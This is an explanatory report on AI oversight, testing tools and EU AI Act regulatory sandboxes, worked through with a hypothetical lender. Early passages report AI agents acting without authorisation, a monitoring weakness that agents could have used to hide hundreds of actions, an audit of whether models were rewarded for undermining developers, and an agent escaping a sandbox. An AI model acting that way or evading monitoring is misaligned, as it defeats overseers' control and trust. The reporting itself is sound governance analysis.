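OpenAI responded on 16 September by publishing six reports of misbehaviour and a framework under which an incident can qualify for disclosure even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. This removes two common excuses for not disclosing incidents. OpenAI still decides which cases to investigate and publish, and according to The Standard, it had acknowledged some earlier incidents only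 after others made them public. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Can leaders oversee what they don't understand?

One objection to all these tools is that they let leaders claim oversight without having it. A director who reads a two-page summary can't tell what its author left out, and the author often works for the manager whose project is under review. Once the board has approved the summary, everyone can point to the approval if something goes wrong, so the summary may protect directors better than it protects customers.

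Some support for this comes from inside the industry. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blames the company's culture, saying it rushes from one launch to the next and leaves too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson is only one person, and others are happy to stay at the company, but few people know better what those reports could and couldn't achieve.

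Directors don't need to understand how a model works, just as they can approve bridges and medicines without being engineers or chemists. But the reports they receive may still omit problems. A director who knows no engineering can rely on a bridge inspector only if the inspector is free to report bad news.

Independence is therefore the harder part of the problem. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports that OpenAI has recently moved some safety work closer to the teams that build its models. This may help staff catch problems early, but it also makes it less clear who can resist a launch. In terms of the banks' "effective challenge", the critics may gain expertise but lose independence.

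In November 2026, however, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

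An earlier review shows how such outsiders can help directors. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the repairs. A summary for a board would probably list these weaknesses as "fixed", but even a director without technical training could ask who had verified the repairs.

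The lender's directors could also test their reporting chain. They could ask the internal auditors to plant a harmless fault in a test copy of the assistant, tell nobody else, and see whether the next report mentions it and how serious the report makes it sound. At each meeting, they could read ten conversations about refusals that an auditor had picked at random. Ten conversations are far too few to estimate a failure rate, but the directors would see what the lender counts as a success.

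## Building tools that serve several audiences from the same evidence

The lender's developers, directors and regulator may all need to know whether the scoring model treats young applicants fairly. If each orders a separate report, the figures will probably differ, because the reports cover different versions of the model, or because one counts all applicants and another only past borrowers. People will then argue about the reports instead of the model. It is better to test once, keep the result with the information people need to interpret it, and show each audience the parts it can use.

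### From a decision to a view

As its model card showed, version 3.2 would have refused 17% of past borrowers under 25 who repaid, but only 9% of those over 30. Suppose the developers have now built version 3.3 to narrow the gap. The lender could organise the evidence in five steps:

1. Name the decision. The head of lending must decide whether version 3.3 may replace version 3.2.
2. State the claim that the decision rests on. "Among past borrowers who repaid, version 3.3 would refuse those under 25 at most five percentage points more often than those over 30."
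3. Choose the test, and decide beforehand which results would support the claim. The developers will run the model on the records of 400 younger and 2,000 older borrowers who repaid.
4. Store the result with its context, such as the model version, the data, the test code and the date.
5. Give each audience its own view of that stored result.

The order matters because a team that starts with the tests it already has will tend to make whatever claims those tests support. SHAP is easy to run, for instance, so a report can fill up with attributions that don't inform any decision.

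Poretschkin and colleagues follow a similar order in their assessment catalogue. An assessor first estimates how much damage a failure could do in each of six areas, such as fairness and reliability, and can skip any area where the potential damage is low. Reliability is never rated low, because an application whose errors did no harm could be replaced by a random number generator. For the other areas, the assessor uses the risks to set objectives and measurable criteria, then uses safeguards and test results to argue that the system meets them. A limit that suits one application would be too lax or too strict for another, so the catalogue sets no universal thresholds and the lender has to defend its five points itself.

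People may also disagree about what would prove a claim. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) found in 18 interviews that respondents largely agreed on what trustworthiness means but differed sharply on how to establish it. It calls their approaches operational, engineering, statistical and containment-based trust. An engineer at the lender might therefore want to inspect the model's design, while the regulator wants refusal rates. Writing the claim down first at least reveals this disagreement before anyone pays for a test. OECD's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* page describes a free tool from the Alan Turing Institute for building and communicating arguments for such claims.

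In the test, version 3.3 refuses 48 of the 400 younger borrowers (12%) and 180 of the 2,000 older ones (9%). The gap is three points, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400 + 0.09 × 0.91 / 2000) ≈ 0.034

so the true gap could lie anywhere from about −0.4 to 6.4 points. The estimate is within the five-point limit, but the data can't rule out a gap above it. Whether version 3.3 passes depends on the rule from the third step, which is why the lender should not write that rule after seeing the result.

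| Audience | Its view of the result |
|---|---|
| Developers | Every refused case, refusals by age and income, versions of the code and data |
| Head of lending | A gap of three points that could be as large as 6.4, the limit of five, and the cost of testing more records |
| Regulator | The claim, the rule and when the lender set it, the figures, and the means to repeat the test |
| Refused applicant | The reasons for her own refusal, from the stored decision |

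### Eleven requirements for a shared testing tool

The most detailed attempt to build such a tool comes from Luxembourg. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that assembles a separate testing environment for each AI system. The software is for regulatory sandboxes, where a company, an authority and outside testers work on the same system and each may see only some of the information. The paper lists 11 requirements, which fall into four groups.

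| Purpose | Requirements | What they would mean for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Fit the tests to the system | An adjustable set of tests; support for outside tools; plug-ins that other people can add | It can combine a fairness test for the scoring model with a test of attacks on the assistant |
| Serve several parties | A dashboard for each role; access rights for each role; automatic reports for different readers | The regulator sees refusal rates, and the lender can't see the regulator's internal notes |
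| Protect the evidence | A log that exposes tampering; a common data format and database; security controls | The regulator can check that nobody altered a result after the test |
| Keep control of the tool | Open-source code; the ability to run anywhere | The regulator can inspect the tool, and customer records stay on the lender's servers |

Three of these requirements shaped the design most. Tests must be adjustable, each role needs its own dashboard, and the tool must be able to run anywhere, not only on its operator's computers. Buscemi and colleagues conclude that each case needs its own configuration, though they don't claim this is the only possible answer.

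They derived the requirements from the AI Act, from talks with authorities and European support programmes, and from their own work as testers. The sources are sensible, but the list is still a design choice. An earlier paper, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025), divided a sandbox into 29 activities and arrived at 15 requirements.

Some requirements also conflict. If the tool runs on the lender's servers, customer data stays private, but the lender controls the clock, storage and network on which the evidence depends. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that their protections for the evidence rely partly on whoever hosts the software.

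### From the questionnaire to the report

A company first completes a questionnaire covering its system's risk category under the AI Act, the sector, the people who use the system or are affected by it, and the qualities to assess. A language model turns the answers into an *AI System Card*, a standard profile available as a PDF for people and as structured data for computers. The user can correct the card before anyone relies on it.

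The card then guides the choice of tests from a catalogue. In October 2026 the catalogue had ten integrated tools. Some test language models for bias, resistance to attacks and performance in several languages. Others test conventional models for issues such as poor accuracy or changes in the incoming data. To join the catalogue, a tool needs working connections to the software, a translation of its output into the common format, templates for its part of the report, and standard documentation. Users currently search the catalogue by hand, using filters such as sector and type of system.

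Next, the user chooses which charts each role may see and which results each report includes. The software creates a testing environment with these settings, and its execution engine connects to the AI system, runs the tests and records the settings of each run.

Results from automated tests and from people with checklists all go into one database. Their common format adds details about AI systems, datasets and legal requirements to an existing standard for software measurements. For the lender, one record might contain the following (simplified, with invented entries).

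| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The gap in refusals by age is at most five points |
| System | Scoring model, version 3.3, approval cut-off 0.50 |
| Data | 2,400 past borrowers who repaid, 2019 to 2023 |
| Test | Refusal rates by age group, test code version 1.4 |
| Result | 12% and 9%, gap of three points, range −0.4 to 6.4 |
| Conditions | Staff phoned customers with arrears throughout the period |
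| Legal requirement | Examination of data for possible bias (AI Act, Article 10) |
| Comment | Legal adviser: "Repeat with more borrowers under 25" |

The dashboard uses these records and lets each party filter the results and comment on them. The report generator inserts the same records into templates and can produce, for instance, a confidential version, a public summary and a file for the regulator. Every version has some mandatory sections.

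A common format makes results easier to compare, but results in the same format can still measure different things. Two lenders could both report a three-point gap even though only one counts customers who withdrew their applications as refusals. The record therefore needs to include the definition of the test as well as the number. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a certification scheme that keeps similar links between requirements and test methods in Jira, a widely used project-management program, so a company can start without specialised software.

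Much of the Configurator is still unproven. Its only reported pilot used the database format, the dashboard and the report generator, but not the questionnaire or the execution engine. The common format works for the ten existing tools, which cover only two broad areas.

### How a hash tree exposes a changed result

The regulator also needs to know that nobody changed a result between the test and the report. The Configurator's log uses ImmuDB, an open-source database that only lets users add entries and protects them with a *hash tree*. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code, or hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a small change to the text gives a different one.

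A toy version with four entries shows how the tree works. Each entry's hash is the remainder when 17 times its number is divided by 101. Two hashes are combined by adding three times the first to seven times the second and taking the remainder after dividing by 101. The last hash, which depends on all four entries, is the root.

After the test, the lender sends the root, 60, to the regulator. A manager later changes the number of young borrowers refused from 48 to 28, which would cut their refusal rate from 12% to 7%.

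| | Original log | Changed log |
|---|---|---|
| Entry 1: 2,400 records loaded | 97 | 97 |
| Entry 2: approval cut-off of 50% | 42 | 42 |
| Entry 3: young borrowers refused (48, later 28) | 8 | **72** |
| Entry 4: 180 older borrowers refused | 30 | 30 |
| Entries 1 and 2 combined | 80 | 80 |
| Entries 3 and 4 combined | 32 | **22** |
| Root | 60 | **91** |

When the regulator recalculates the root from the changed log, she gets 91 instead of 60 and knows something has changed. With this toy function, a manager could alter a second entry to bring the root back to 60. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a function such as SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs.

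The tree also lets the regulator check one entry without seeing the others, which may be confidential. To check the third entry, she needs only that entry, the hash of the fourth (30) and the combined hash of the first two (80). In a log of a million entries, she would need about twenty hashes.

This protection depends on the regulator receiving the root before the change. If the lender has the only copy of the root, it can alter the entry, recalculate the tree and present 91 as the original root. The regulator also can't recover the true number from the tree, so someone has to keep a copy of the log.

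Even a published root can't expose a test that never took place. If the lender avoids testing the model on self-employed applicants because it expects a bad result, the log has no entry to alter, and the root will match perfectly. It will also match if someone enters 28 from the start. The same applies to tests that the lender ran privately and didn't log. Suppose version 3.3 has a 20% chance of passing a noisy test each time the developers draw a new sample. If they try five times, the chance of at least one pass is

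1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

and they could log only that one. A partial remedy is to log the plan first, so that a planned test without a result leaves a visible gap. But only an independent tester, or a sample that the lender has never seen, would do much against private rehearsals.

The Configurator's log covers only the execution engine and the dashboard so far, and the pilot generated no logs at all.

### AI Verify, COMPL-AI, HELM and PARMA

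Buscemi and colleagues compare their tool with several others, four of which are especially relevant to a lender or its regulator.

The *AI Verify Testing Framework*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, covers 11 principles, such as human oversight. For each principle, it sets out the desired outcomes, the processes that should lead to them, and the evidence that a company has followed those processes. The company works through the checks and can produce a summary report of how well its practices match the framework. Technical tests complement these checks. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot the foundation launched in February 2025, which matched organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms.

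*COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) translates the AI Act into technical requirements for language models and then into benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Some duties translate well. For example, the Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system, so COMPL-AI asks the model in 74 scenarios whether it is human, sometimes with misleading questions, and counts how often the answer is no.

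Other duties translate less well. The Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Guldimann and colleagues found no method for this that works well enough on large models, so they measure whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They sort its answers into groups by confidence and calculate the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

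If the assistant gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 70 are right, and another 100 with 60% confidence, of which 60 are right, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10. This figure helps people decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't show how the model reached the answer, so labelling it "interpretability" on a dashboard would mislead readers.

Guldimann and colleagues offer no benchmark for explainability because they found no adequate tools to explain a language model's output or to measure how explainable it is. They also test the model in isolation, so a good result for the assistant's underlying model wouldn't cover the instructions and file access that the lender has added. They warn that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force.

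HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) runs different models under the same conditions and measures qualities such as accuracy, robustness, fairness and toxicity. It would suit a lender comparing suppliers, but it was not built around a particular lender's customers.

*PARMA* (2024) is a blueprint for a testing platform that should let model providers, auditors and makers of test tools work together on automated tests that others can repeat. Pintz, Becker and Mock (2025) develop part of this idea in *A Modular AI Testing Framework for Trustworthy AI*. They observe that developers tend to build AI tests into their own software, and they propose strictly separating the test code from the system under test. Their working example tests models that detect objects in images.

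| Tool | Main use | Main limit in a test with several parties, according to Buscemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | Checking a company's processes and systems against a framework | No documented way to merge results from arbitrary outside tools |
| COMPL-AI | Testing language models against AI Act duties | A fixed set of benchmarks, for language models only |
| HELM | Comparing language models under equal conditions | A single benchmark that can't take in tests made for one sector |
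| PARMA | Planning a platform for several parties | Leaves the software, data formats and hosting to whoever adopts it |

Buscemi and colleagues, who designed the Configurator, judged the other tools in this comparison against their own requirements and left out commercial tools without public documentation. They also gave the Configurator credit for features that the pilot had not used, such as access rights for different roles. The limits in the table are plausible, but they mostly reflect the other tools' different purposes. For example, a lender that only wants to compare two suppliers doesn't need the Configurator.

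### The company's influence over the tests

A company can make its system look good, without falsifying anything, by leaving out the tests it expects to fail. If eight tests are relevant and a lender knows its model will fail two, it can run only the other six and report a pass rate of 100% instead of 75%.

Buscemi and colleagues designed the Configurator for cases in which an outside tester chooses the tests in consultation with the company, and the authority can require a minimum set. The log and the report are meant to record which tests were chosen, so the authority can also see what was not tested. Buscemi and colleagues admit that this reduces the conflict of interest without removing it, and leave open who should have the final say.

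A regulator needs to know which tests were possible as well as which were completed, so the report should list every relevant test in the catalogue that nobody ran, with the reason. She could also add one test without telling the company in advance, which would make it riskier for the company to prepare only for the tests it expects.

The catalogue limits what people will think to test. The project team reviewed all ten tools in it. Buscemi and colleagues plan to admit outside tools and give a badge to those that pass a check, but nobody has settled which authority should confirm that a tool tests what the law requires.

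### A system card with no measured error rate

The language model that drafts the system card sometimes misclassifies the sector, describes the affected groups too vaguely, or gives more detail on one run than on another. Buscemi and colleagues noticed these mistakes during internal use but have not measured how often they happen. Users corrected them by hand, which works only if someone reads the card carefully.

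A mistake at this step can undermine all the later ones. If the scoring model's card lists loan officers but not applicants, the user may never look for fairness tests. The report could then leave out the people the system affects most, even if the log is intact and every test the user ran is accurate.

*AIReg-Bench* (2025) shows how researchers could measure such errors. It contains 120 excerpts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems and measures how well language models assess whether the systems comply with the AI Act. Experts could similarly write correct system cards for 120 completed questionnaires. The language model would draft each card five times, and the experts would count serious omissions and differences between runs. If none of the 120 questionnaires led to a serious error, the error rate for similar questionnaires could still be as high as 2.5%, at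 95% confidence.

Buscemi and colleagues plan to replace the single request to the language model with an AI agent whose output the software checks against the card's formal structure. This would catch missing fields, but not wrong entries that look plausible. For some fields, ordinary software would be better than a language model. The lender knows that it works in consumer credit, for example, and ordinary software can copy that answer from the questionnaire to the card without error.

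### Views that simplify until they mislead

A short view can hide uncertainty, as a green label can in a board report. Using the record for version 3.3, the software could correctly show the head of lending that "the gap of three points is below the limit of five". He might then approve the model without learning that the gap could be 6.4 points. The regulator, who sees the range in the same record, might object to the model.

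Scores carry a similar risk. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems on performance characterisation, measurement of bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. The scores are meant to help users decide how much to trust a system, and separate scores are better than an average, which would let good usability hide poor security. But a hurried reader could take a high score for "performance characterisation" to mean that the system performs well, when the name suggests only that someone has measured its performance well.

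Access rights make the problem harder, because the setting that hides a trade secret can also hide a bad result. The Configurator's mandatory report sections offer some protection if the authority decides what goes into them. In the lender's case, these sections should include the version tested, the range of uncertainty, any failed tests and any relevant tests that nobody ran. A view may leave out details unless they would change its reader's decision. The lender can check this by giving some people the short view and others the full record, then comparing their decisions.

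### Testing whether people decide better

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels at which researchers can evaluate an explanation. The same levels apply to evaluating dashboards and reports.

| Level | Who does what | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task, or something close to it | Inspectors decide whether to investigate realistic cases |
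| Human-grounded | Other people do a simplified task | Students use a chart to say which of two models refuses more young people |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part, and researchers calculate a substitute measure | Software measures how closely an explanation matches the model |

The less demanding levels help discard bad designs early. If students misread a chart, inspectors may well misread it too. But a faithful explanation may still be useless to an inspector, and a chart that students read correctly may not contain the information she needs. Only the first level directly tests whether the tool improves decisions.

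Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, worked on a system at a car manufacturer that recommends how much to contribute to labour and parts when customers make goodwill claims for repairs. They showed 23 managers and other staff four designs for explaining a recommendation. About half preferred a text that ranked the most important inputs and added some of the decision logic. Participants generally preferred to look at individual cases, although the researchers had expected managers and business specialists to want an overview of the whole system. This is a good reason to ask an audience what it wants to see before designing its view.

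The median participant also agreed that the explanations increased their trust and would help them finish faster. This doesn't show that they would make better decisions, because the study was a survey without a comparison group and people can also come to trust wrong recommendations. Haas and colleagues also report that the groups agreed, because a statistical test found no difference between them. But with only 11 users, six developers and six people in the group that included managers, such a test would reliably detect only large differences. BMW funded the study and employed two of the researchers, although they state that the company had no part in its design. Haas and colleagues warn that more trust may lead people to rely too heavily on the system, and suggest monitoring decisions for signs of this.

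A controlled experiment could answer the question more directly. The regulator would prepare realistic files on lenders, some with a planted problem and some without, and randomly assign inspectors to the old report or the new dashboard. She would count missed problems and false alarms, and record how long each decision took and how confident the inspector was. Some files should contain a reassuring summary of bad evidence, because inspectors using a tool that only makes them more confident would do well on the easy files and badly on these.

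If inspectors decide correctly in 60% of cases with the old report, and the dashboard would raise this to 75%, the experiment needs about 150 decisions with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Ten inspectors in each group could supply these by judging 15 files each. The regulator would need somewhat more decisions than this, because decisions by the same inspector tend to resemble each other. If she doesn't have twenty inspectors, each one could use both tools on different files, in random order, so that inspectors' strictness affects both tools' results equally.

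## What a regulatory sandbox is and how one runs

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator supervises a company for a limited time while it develops or tests an AI system, on terms both have agreed. The AI Act's definition, which the Brussels research institute FARI quotes, adds that the system must be innovative and that the work must follow a sandbox plan. Without a sandbox, a regulator usually examines a system after the company has finished building it, when changes are expensive.

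Programmers used the word "sandbox" before regulators did, to mean a closed-off part of a computer system where a program can run without touching anything else. News reports of an AI agent escaping its sandbox refer to this kind. Even accounts of the EU's rules can confuse it with a regulatory sandbox, which is a legal programme. *ΕΕ*, from the Greek business site newmoney, describes the legal programme as an isolated digital environment for testing unknown systems. The table distinguishes the regulatory sandbox from four things people confuse with it.

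| Term | What it is | What it could tell the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated software environment | A closed space for running a program | Whether the assistant tries to open files it shouldn't |
| Testbed | Equipment, data or premises for tests | Whether the scoring model copes with unusual records |
| Pilot | A small or temporary first use | Whether loan officers can work with the new version |
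| Conformity assessment | A check of a system against legal requirements before use | Whether it may put the system into use |
| Regulatory sandbox | A supervised project with an agreed plan and an end date | What the law demands of a new kind of system, and whether its tests address that |

One project can involve all five. Governments also pilot their own policies. The Directorate-General for Research and Innovation's *Promoting policy experimentation in Europe* (2026) describes these pilots as small or temporary measures that policymakers later expand or drop. In a sandbox, a company runs the experiment, though the authority may learn from it that a rule needs changing.

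### From British finance to every EU country

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox in 2016. New financial firms needed authorisation before they could serve customers, but had little evidence to support an application until they had served some. The FCA let them test on a small scale first.

The idea then spread to other countries and industries. According to FARI, several EU laws of 2024 provide for sandboxes, in fields from net-zero technologies to cyber resilience, but the AI Act goes furthest by making them mandatory in every member state. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Digital Omnibus moved it to 2 August 2027. A country can also meet the requirement by sharing a sandbox with others, if its own companies get equivalent coverage.

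Article 57 of the Act sets out what a sandbox must do, and Article 58 requires the European Commission to write common rules for running one. The Commission issued these rules in Implementing Regulation 2026/2487 of 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces its recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain a law's purpose and help readers interpret it.

### The application

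Suppose the lender is planning version 4.0 of its scoring model, which would use a year of each applicant's bank transactions. The lender hopes this will let it approve some people it now refuses because they have little credit history.

According to newmoney, sandbox applicants must show that their system is not yet on the market or has changed substantially. Version 4.0 would probably qualify, but version 3.3 probably wouldn't, because it only adjusts an existing model. Sandboxes are also for providers and prospective providers, so a bank that only used a scoring model it had bought would need the maker to apply.

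The authority then weighs the application against several criteria:

- whether the project faces a real legal or practical difficulty
- how much the authority and the wider industry could learn from it
- how far it serves the public interest
- how mature the proposal is, given the authority's own capacity
- how innovative the system is.

The last criterion matters for transparency tools. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), a draft of the same rules, based novelty on a system's technology or its application to a new field. The final recitals also count new ways of complying with the law and better safeguards for fundamental rights. The lender could therefore present a new method of explaining refusals as its project's innovation, even if the model were ordinary.

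Small companies have priority and take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. The lender is too large to qualify, so the authority may charge it the actual cost of the work. If the authority rejects its application, the lender can appeal, see its file and get reasons.

The timing gives the lender a reason to stay out of a sandbox. The high-risk duties start in December 2027, four months after the deadline for setting up sandboxes, and mostly don't apply to systems already in use by then. If the lender launched version 4.0 in November 2027, it might avoid those duties for years. If it entered a sandbox in August instead, it could easily still be testing when the duties began.

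### The plan

The lender and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which sets out the lender's objectives, the safeguards against risks and the help the authority will give. If the lender wants to test on real customers, the plan must cover that too. A short version might contain the following invented entries.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Legal question | Which bank transactions may the model use? |
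| Claim about explanations | When the lender tells a refused applicant what change would have led to approval, the statement is true |
| Test | Make the stated change in 500 refused applications and run the model again. At least 490 must pass |
| Trial | 300 loans of up to €2,000 to people whom version 3.3 would refuse |
| Pause | If 20 of the first 100 borrowers miss three payments |
| Safeguards | Borrowers know that they are in a trial, and a loan officer reviews every decision |
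| Records | The lender sends the authority the root of its test log every day |
| End | Nine months after the first loan |

The authority should check whether such numbers work as intended. If version 4.0's prediction is right and 12% of these borrowers will miss three payments, there is about a 1.5% chance that 20 or more of the first 100 will do so, so the rule would rarely stop a trial that was going as predicted. If the true figure were 25%, the rule would stop the trial about nine times in ten.

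The end date is harder to set. A two-year loan can fail long after a nine-month sandbox closes, so the trial can measure early missed payments but not final losses. Even for missed payments, 300 loans would be enough to estimate a rate near 12% only to within about four percentage points. The plan could require the lender to send the authority the final results later, since otherwise nobody outside the company may see them.

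### Supervised testing

During the project, the authority gives guidance on what the law expects and how to meet it. It also supervises the work to identify risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to check whether the countermeasures are effective. The tests can take place in a physical, digital or hybrid setting, as Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes, and authorities may use existing testbeds such as the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities.

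The main benefit for the lender is getting answers to legal questions before launch. Its lawyers may not know whether the model can legally use records of pharmacy payments, which may help predict missed repayments but may also reveal illness. Outside the sandbox, the lender would have to guess and might learn years later that it had guessed wrong.

The rules stay in force in a sandbox. Article 57 requires authorities to use any discretion they have to support innovation, within the limits of the law, but it does not exempt participants from compliance requirements. *Regulatory Sandbox*, a German trade article, says that participants can get temporary relief from some of these requirements, such as documentation duties. A lender that plans its project around such relief might not get it.

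### Personal data

Article 59 does relax one rule. It lets participants reuse personal data that someone lawfully collected for another purpose, so that they can develop and test certain systems in the sandbox. The systems must serve a substantial public interest in one of the listed areas, which include public health, the environment and transport safety. The conditions are strict:

- Anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough to meet the Act's requirements.
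- The data stay in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can enter.
- The processing leads to no decision that affects the people concerned.
- The company keeps logs during the project and deletes the data afterwards.
- It records how and why it trained and tested the system, and the authority publishes a short summary of the project.

The lender can't use this route, because consumer credit is not on the list and a trial that grants loans leads to decisions about people. The lender therefore needs an ordinary legal basis under the GDPR for every bank transaction it reads. In its formal comments on the draft, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees data protection in the EU's institutions, asked the Commission to state this requirement expressly for systems outside Article 59. The final recitals contain no such statement. The requirement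 still applies, because the AI Act leaves data protection law intact, but a small company could easily assume that the authority's approval covers its use of data.

The EDPS also recommended that each plan list the categories of personal data and the safeguards for them. The lender should do this even if it isn't required, because the data protection authority has to supervise this part of the project and a list would give it something specific to approve or reject.

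### Suspension

Any significant risk found during testing must lead to adequate countermeasures. If no effective ones are possible, the authority can suspend the tests or the lender's participation, temporarily or permanently, and must inform the EU's AI Office. According to newmoney, the new regulation requires authorities to give the AI Office their reasons without undue delay and to suspend any project that poses serious and irreparable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

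Under the lender's own pause rule, nobody has to prove that a risk is significant. The lender has promised to stop making new loans if 20 borrowers miss their payments. But the rule counts only missed payments. If a loan officer noticed that the model was refusing people who had paid for cancer treatment, the authority would have to consider stopping the trial even if every borrower was paying on time.

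### Fines and damages

Participants get some protection from fines. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, the authorities impose no administrative fines for infringements of the AI Act if the company keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. For other laws, the protection depends on whether the authority responsible for that law actively took part and gave guidance. The table applies these rules to four possible problems in the trial, assuming that the lender did what was required of it.

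| Problem | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The agreed tests for bias turn out to fall short of the AI Act | No fine |
| The data protection authority accepted the use of pharmacy payments, but a court later finds it unlawful | No fine under the GDPR |
| The loans break consumer credit rules, and the authority for those rules took no part | A fine is possible |
| A borrower suffers a loss because of the model's mistake | The borrower can claim damages under the usual liability rules |

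The lender should therefore ask at the start which authorities will join, because each absent one leaves a gap in its protection. It should also read the wording closely, because the sentence on damages covers "providers and prospective providers", while the one on fines mentions only prospective providers. A company with an earlier version of its system already in use might have to argue that it counts as a prospective provider of the new version.

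This arrangement seems reasonable, because without it a company would be foolish to show an authority its unsolved problems. Extending it to damages would be much harder to defend, because borrowers would then bear the losses from an experiment they had no say in planning.

### Written proof and exit report

The authority always writes the lender an exit report, which covers the activities, their results and the lessons learned. If the lender asks, the authority also supplies written proof of the activities "successfully carried out". An executive who sees only the written proof could easily miss a failed test, and should also ask for the exit report.

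Neither document is an approval or a declaration of conformity. The recitals state that leaving a sandbox creates no presumption that the system complies with the Act. But market surveillance authorities and notified bodies, the organisations that certify some products, must take both documents positively into account and speed up their assessments to a reasonable extent. This helps the lender less than it would help a maker of medical devices, because the scoring model needs no outside certification. The exit report would help mainly if an authority investigated version 4.0 after launch, and only for the version and conditions the lender had tested.

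The draft asked authorities to take account of common templates, but the final recitals say authorities should apply them and may adjust them only where a project strictly needs it. Reports from different countries should therefore be easier to compare. The final recitals also repeat the duty to count sandbox evidence in a company's favour, where the draft only encouraged parallel talks with a notified body. This is mostly a change of emphasis, because Article 57 already contained the duty.

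### Who may read the exit report

The public sees an exit report only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree. Even the Commission and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which coordinates national authorities, need the company's consent to see one. The lender could therefore agree to publish a favorable report and withhold a damaging one. The authority that wrote the damaging report would still have it and would keep all its supervisory powers.

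The draft had two provisions on publishing exit reports or their key findings, and the EDPS asked whether the second applied when a participant had refused to publish the whole report. This matters because the key findings would be enough to warn other lenders about pharmacy payments. The final recitals encourage authorities to share each project's results while respecting confidentiality, but don't make publication compulsory. They add that a published report must be in at least one official EU language, preferably one that many companies in other countries can read.

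Some information becomes public without the company's consent. Each authority must report every year on its sandbox's results, incidents and lessons, and publish the report or an abstract online. A journalist could learn there that a credit-scoring trial had been suspended, though an applicant who had unknowingly been part of the lender's trial wouldn't find her own case.

### The planned EU-level sandbox

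The Digital Omnibus also allows, but does not require, the AI Office to set up an EU-wide sandbox. The law firm CMS, writing about the original proposal, expected it to operate from 2028, but Article 57 now gives no date.

The European sandbox would cover systems that the AI Office supervises. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, these include some systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them, while national authorities remain responsible for financial institutions, among others. So the lender would have to take both of its systems to a national sandbox. The assistant's supplier might qualify for the European one with its own chatbot. If the supplier is based outside the EU and joins a sandbox, it must pay fees and appoint a representative in the EU who answers for its compliance, according to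 newmoney.

### What other schemes relax

The FCA's scheme can go further than the AI Act's because the FCA may waive or modify its own rules for a test, though it can't set aside an Act of Parliament. It can also grant an authorisation restricted to the test, give individual guidance, or promise in some cases not to take enforcement action. In return, a firm must offer something new that could benefit consumers, be ready to test it, limit the scale of the test, protect the customers involved, and plan how the test will end.

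A waiver makes testing easier, but the evidence may not carry over to normal conditions. Suppose an authority let the lender skip the review by loan officers during its trial. The lender would learn how version 4.0 performs alone, but not whether officers catch its mistakes. Under the AI Act, the lender follows the same rules during the trial as it will afterwards, so its results are more directly useful, though the offer may attract fewer companies.

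EU governments have now accepted exemptions in principle for other fields. On 4 December 2026, the member states agreed on a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes that lets participants get temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, The Brussels Times reports. In exchange, national rules should settle who may take part, who is liable, how to protect confidential information, and how a product reaches the market afterwards. The recommendation also calls for procedures to end experiments that fail or could cause harm.

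The recommendation isn't binding, and according to Europalov it concerns areas that EU legislation doesn't yet cover, so it doesn't change AI Act sandboxes. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) still interprets the Commission's proposal for the recommendation as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That could happen if governments repeal rules that sandbox results show to be unnecessary, but a recommendation can't require them to.

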